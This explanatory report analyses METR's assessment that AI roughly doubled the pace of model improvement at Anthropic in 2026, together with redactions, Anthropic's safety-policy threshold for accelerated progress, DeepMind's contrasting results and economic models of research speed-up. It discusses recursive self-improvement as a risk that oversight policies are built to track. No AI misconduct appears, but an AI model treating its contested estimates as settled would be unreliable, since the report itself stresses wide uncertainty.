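At Anthropic's invitation, METR's staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with employees. The staff also saw benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and figures on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

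The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the index rises as much in one year as it previously would have in almost two years.

The result depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use.

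METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR measured for that period, an acceleration of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.6.

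### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in the rate of progress, not 80% of the research. If models are improving at 2.0 times the old rate, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1.0. Without AI the rate would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies progress by 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7, the same factor that the AI Futures Project used in its forecast. If models were improving at 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, the factor would be about 1.2 or 2.1.

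People still run the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the models mainly as research assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of the findings but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

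The acceleration could have come from higher spending at Anthropic rather than from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Steady growth can't explain the change either, because a company that triples its training compute every year gets the same boost before and after October 2025. But Anthropic could also have spent more on experiments, staff and training environments. METR probably considered much of this, since it looked at headcount and several kinds of computing power. It estimates that about a fifth of the acceleration came from causes other than AI, and thinks such causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

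The economist Robin Hanson lists further possibilities in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*. Anthropic may have had a one-time jump, tuned its models to the benchmarks, or moved computing power from general training to reinforcement learning. Moving computing power could raise scores quickly, without any increase in the total or any help from AI, because the index consists largely of tasks that a program can mark, which suit reinforcement learning. This would stop raising scores once there was little computing power left to move.

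Hanson also argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. This is some evidence against a large effect across the economy, but it has little bearing on a company that uses unreleased models and far more computing power than an ordinary employer.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

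The redactions make the estimate of 80% much harder to assess than the estimate of 1.9, which rests on index scores that METR could discuss in public. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are missing. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

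Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the hidden evidence is open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause. According to thezvi, the METR team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes its judgement more credible. But almost all of the data came from Anthropic, which turned down a small number of requests.

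### Anthropic's own threshold

The speed of progress also has a formal role in Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra explains it, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

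Anthropic's public position changed considerably during 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| April | The acceleration is "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI |
| August, public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private version | The best estimate is just below 2, and exceeding 2 "seems plausible" |
| Early November, stock-market filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
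| 10 November, amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The two August versions differ mainly in emphasis, but the difference matters because the threshold is exactly two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In fairness to Anthropic, the private version also described its estimate as more likely to be too high than too low.

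After seeing both versions and other internal data, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

According to Anthropic's amended filing, the company based the declaration of 10 November on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The declaration therefore isn't independent evidence that progress has doubled. The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough.

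Anthropic's 26% figure measures something different, the share of model research that Claude leads under supervision. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the researcher Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to delegate as the earlier ones. They may well be harder, since people tend to delegate the easiest work first.

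### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its assessment in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that AI had written more than 75% of the company's production code, but that DeepMind found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and rated the risk from it as low for now. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

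The share of code changes that staff handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still had to work on the other 88%, and they remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. Argon solved only about half of the problems in an internal test.

DeepMind also has a capability index, built from 92 tests. It had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The newer rate is about 1.3 times the older one, a ratio METR wouldn't have found surprising for Anthropic. With only about half a year of data, the result is compatible with either no acceleration or a moderate one. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

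Google's executives sounded more enthusiastic. In the same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on a path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini helping to build its next version. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that such self-improvement was driving the recent leap in DeepMind's models' abilities, and that people would continue to oversee the process.

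Both accounts could be accurate. Google released more models after the October assessment, including Neon in November, and AI may have contributed more to those. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "self-improvement" loosely, to mean any help that Gemini gives its developers. But an interview about how Google is catching up with its rivals is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the only trend DeepMind has reported is not significant.

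### Why faster coding speeds up research less

DeepMind's combination of mostly AI-written code and no measurable acceleration is less strange than it looks. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a share f of the work by a factor s makes the whole faster by a factor of only

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding eight times faster, so f = 0.5 and s = 8. A job that used to take 16 days now takes nine, with eight days for the other work and one for the coding. The job gets done 16/9, or about 1.8, times faster. Even instant coding would only make the job twice as fast.

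Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses AI to improve algorithms, is a good example of AI speeding up AI development. It made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that this cut training time by about 1%. The calculation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, and no improvement to it could have saved more than that.

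Under the same formula, research would go about 1.35 times faster if Claude completed its 26% of the work instantly and contributed nothing to the rest. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people spend time supervising it.

The average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at the company. The Decoder notes that Anthropic considers the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

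### When more code replaces other work

Amdahl's law assumes that research always needs code and other work in the same proportions, so the 16-day job requires no more code after coding gets faster. In practice, people do more of whatever has become easier. A researcher who used to spend a day working out which of two training settings was better might now have an agent write and test both versions.

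Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code figure to test the assumption in July 2026. If the proportions really were fixed and coding had taken half the time, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold increase would be impossible, so Kwa (2026) replaced the formula with a more flexible one from economics:

researcher speed-up = (f · s^(σ−1) + 1 − f)^(1/(σ−1))

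The new quantity σ measures how easily code can take the place of other work. When σ is 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes s^f, which for s = 8 and f = 0.5 is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Kwa then calculated how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code:

| Ease of replacement (σ) | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
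|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor replacement for other work, coding must have become extremely fast to explain the increase in code output, which leaves researchers far more time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, a modest speed-up is enough, because researchers switch most of their time to coding. The results agree so closely partly by luck, because the two effects cancel when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

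The calculation assumes that every line of code is equally useful, which is a much bigger assumption than the value of σ. Kwa therefore also considered a case in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which gave an estimate of 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2.

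Some of the code would never have been worth writing by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. If AI code were twice as long as necessary and half of what remained were useless for research, the eightfold increase would shrink to twofold. The square-root rule would then give a researcher speed-up of only 1.4 times, and Amdahl's law would no longer be clearly ruled out.

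Kwa doubts that the discount is this large. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code by the start of that period, so longer code probably doesn't explain most of the later increase. The calculation also leaves out any help from AI with reading, planning or analysis. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to about 3.2. Kwa settles on an estimate of roughly 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

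Kwa makes a good case against rigidly fixed proportions, because researchers can clearly use easily produced code to save effort elsewhere. The exact figure is much less certain, because it depends on a single measure that gives higher scores to longer code. It also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that helps research most, but they may favor having an agent write code because it can be more fun than other work.

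### From faster researchers to better models

A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, making researchers 2.83 times faster with the same computing power speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling the pace of research would require researchers to be about 3.5 times faster.

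The speed-up in model improvement is smaller still, because better algorithms are only one source of that improvement. Another is additional computing power for training, which AI help with research doesn't make grow faster. If each source used to provide half of the improvement, making algorithmic progress 1.8 times faster would raise the total rate to 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 = 1.4 times what it was. An eightfold increase in code thus speeds up the researcher by a factor of about 2.8, research by 1.8 and model improvement by 1.4.

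Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's finding that the pace of model improvement has doubled. If training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers have also been using up the easier ideas faster than before, so the required increase in labour may now be about 10 times.

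A gain of 10 means that every researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

Kwa's 2.5 is far below Cotra's 10. They describe different periods, and Anthropic's staff have had stronger internal models since the second quarter. Help with work other than coding might also account for some of the difference. The true acceleration may also be smaller than two, or more of it may come from causes other than AI. In either case, researchers wouldn't need to be nearly so much faster. The published evidence isn't enough to choose confidently between these explanations, but the gap is a reason to be more cautious about the doubling than its confidence interval alone would suggest.

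### What staff report about themselves

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds it striking that 12 is so close to the calculated figure of 10.

The agreement would be stronger evidence if people were good at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, according to METR's summary on 3Blue1Brown. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

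The slowdown result is long out of date, since the models in the trial were much weaker than current ones. Kwa attributes part of the developers' misjudgement to their inexperience with AI. By 2026, developers were so reluctant to work without AI that METR couldn't carry out a similar trial. The lesson that people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up is more lasting, because someone who sees an agent finish an hour of typing in a minute may not notice the time spent on instructions, waiting and corrections.

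People can also report their time savings accurately and still overstate how much AI helps them. Someone who builds a tool in one hour that would have taken 20 may report a twentyfold gain, but if the tool was worth only two hours of ordinary work, the real gain is twofold. Individual gains also don't add up to an equal gain for the group, because ten people who finish their experiments sooner may wait for the same chips or reviewer.

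Anthropic's more formal survey has similar problems. In March 2026, 130 employees gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to its sample size, the lack of detail in its questions and their framing. METR also gave the Slack polls very little weight because people had put little effort into answering them. The rise from one poll to the next may still be informative if staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time.

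### A single speed-up or one that keeps growing

If Anthropic had adopted one very good coding tool in October 2025 and never improved it, its research could have become twice as fast and stayed at that speed, which would appear on a chart of progress as a steeper straight line. In recursive self-improvement, faster research produces better models, which make research faster again, so the line curves upwards.

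A year of data is barely enough to distinguish a one-time jump in the pace of progress from a steady acceleration. If the old pace was one month of progress per calendar month, a pace that jumps to 2 and stays there gives 24 months of progress in a year, and so does a pace that climbs steadily from 1 to 3. During that year, the two totals never differ by more than three months of progress. METR's average of 1.9 is consistent with either pattern. In the following year, the constant pace would give another 24 months of progress, while the climbing pace would give 48 if it kept climbing at the same rate.

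There aren't many data points either. Thezvi acknowledges that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The evidence for a lasting change in the rate depends heavily on a few models that Anthropic finished between July and October. The published estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within a few weeks, but the later estimates added new models to much the same history, so the rise doesn't show that the acceleration was growing.

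Epoch AI faced the same difficulty when it analysed capability trends in April 2026. It fitted straight lines, lines with a single bend, and several curves that keep getting steeper. The acceleration it found came mainly from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Humans invented reasoning models, and progress could have accelerated in this way without any help from AI.

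One argument suggests that AI's effect is growing. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a fixed amount of help from AI should produce a burst of progress that gradually fades, and keeping up a doubled pace requires more and more help. If the pace really has stayed at about double while the other causes from late 2025 faded, AI's contribution must have grown. However, a year may be too short for the slowdown from using up easier ideas to appear. METR also believes that AI's contribution has grown, but its reasons are redacted.

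AI's growing help with research may not lead to runaway growth, because new ideas may get harder to find just as quickly. METR saw no clear sign that algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But it isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

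An experiment could measure the feedback more directly than any trend. Anthropic could give comparable teams the same research problems and computing power, let some use its newest internal model and others its models from six or twelve months ago, and compare what they achieve. This would be the swap test for self-improving agents at the scale of a company. If each new model sped up research by more than the one before, that would be good evidence of a self-reinforcing process.
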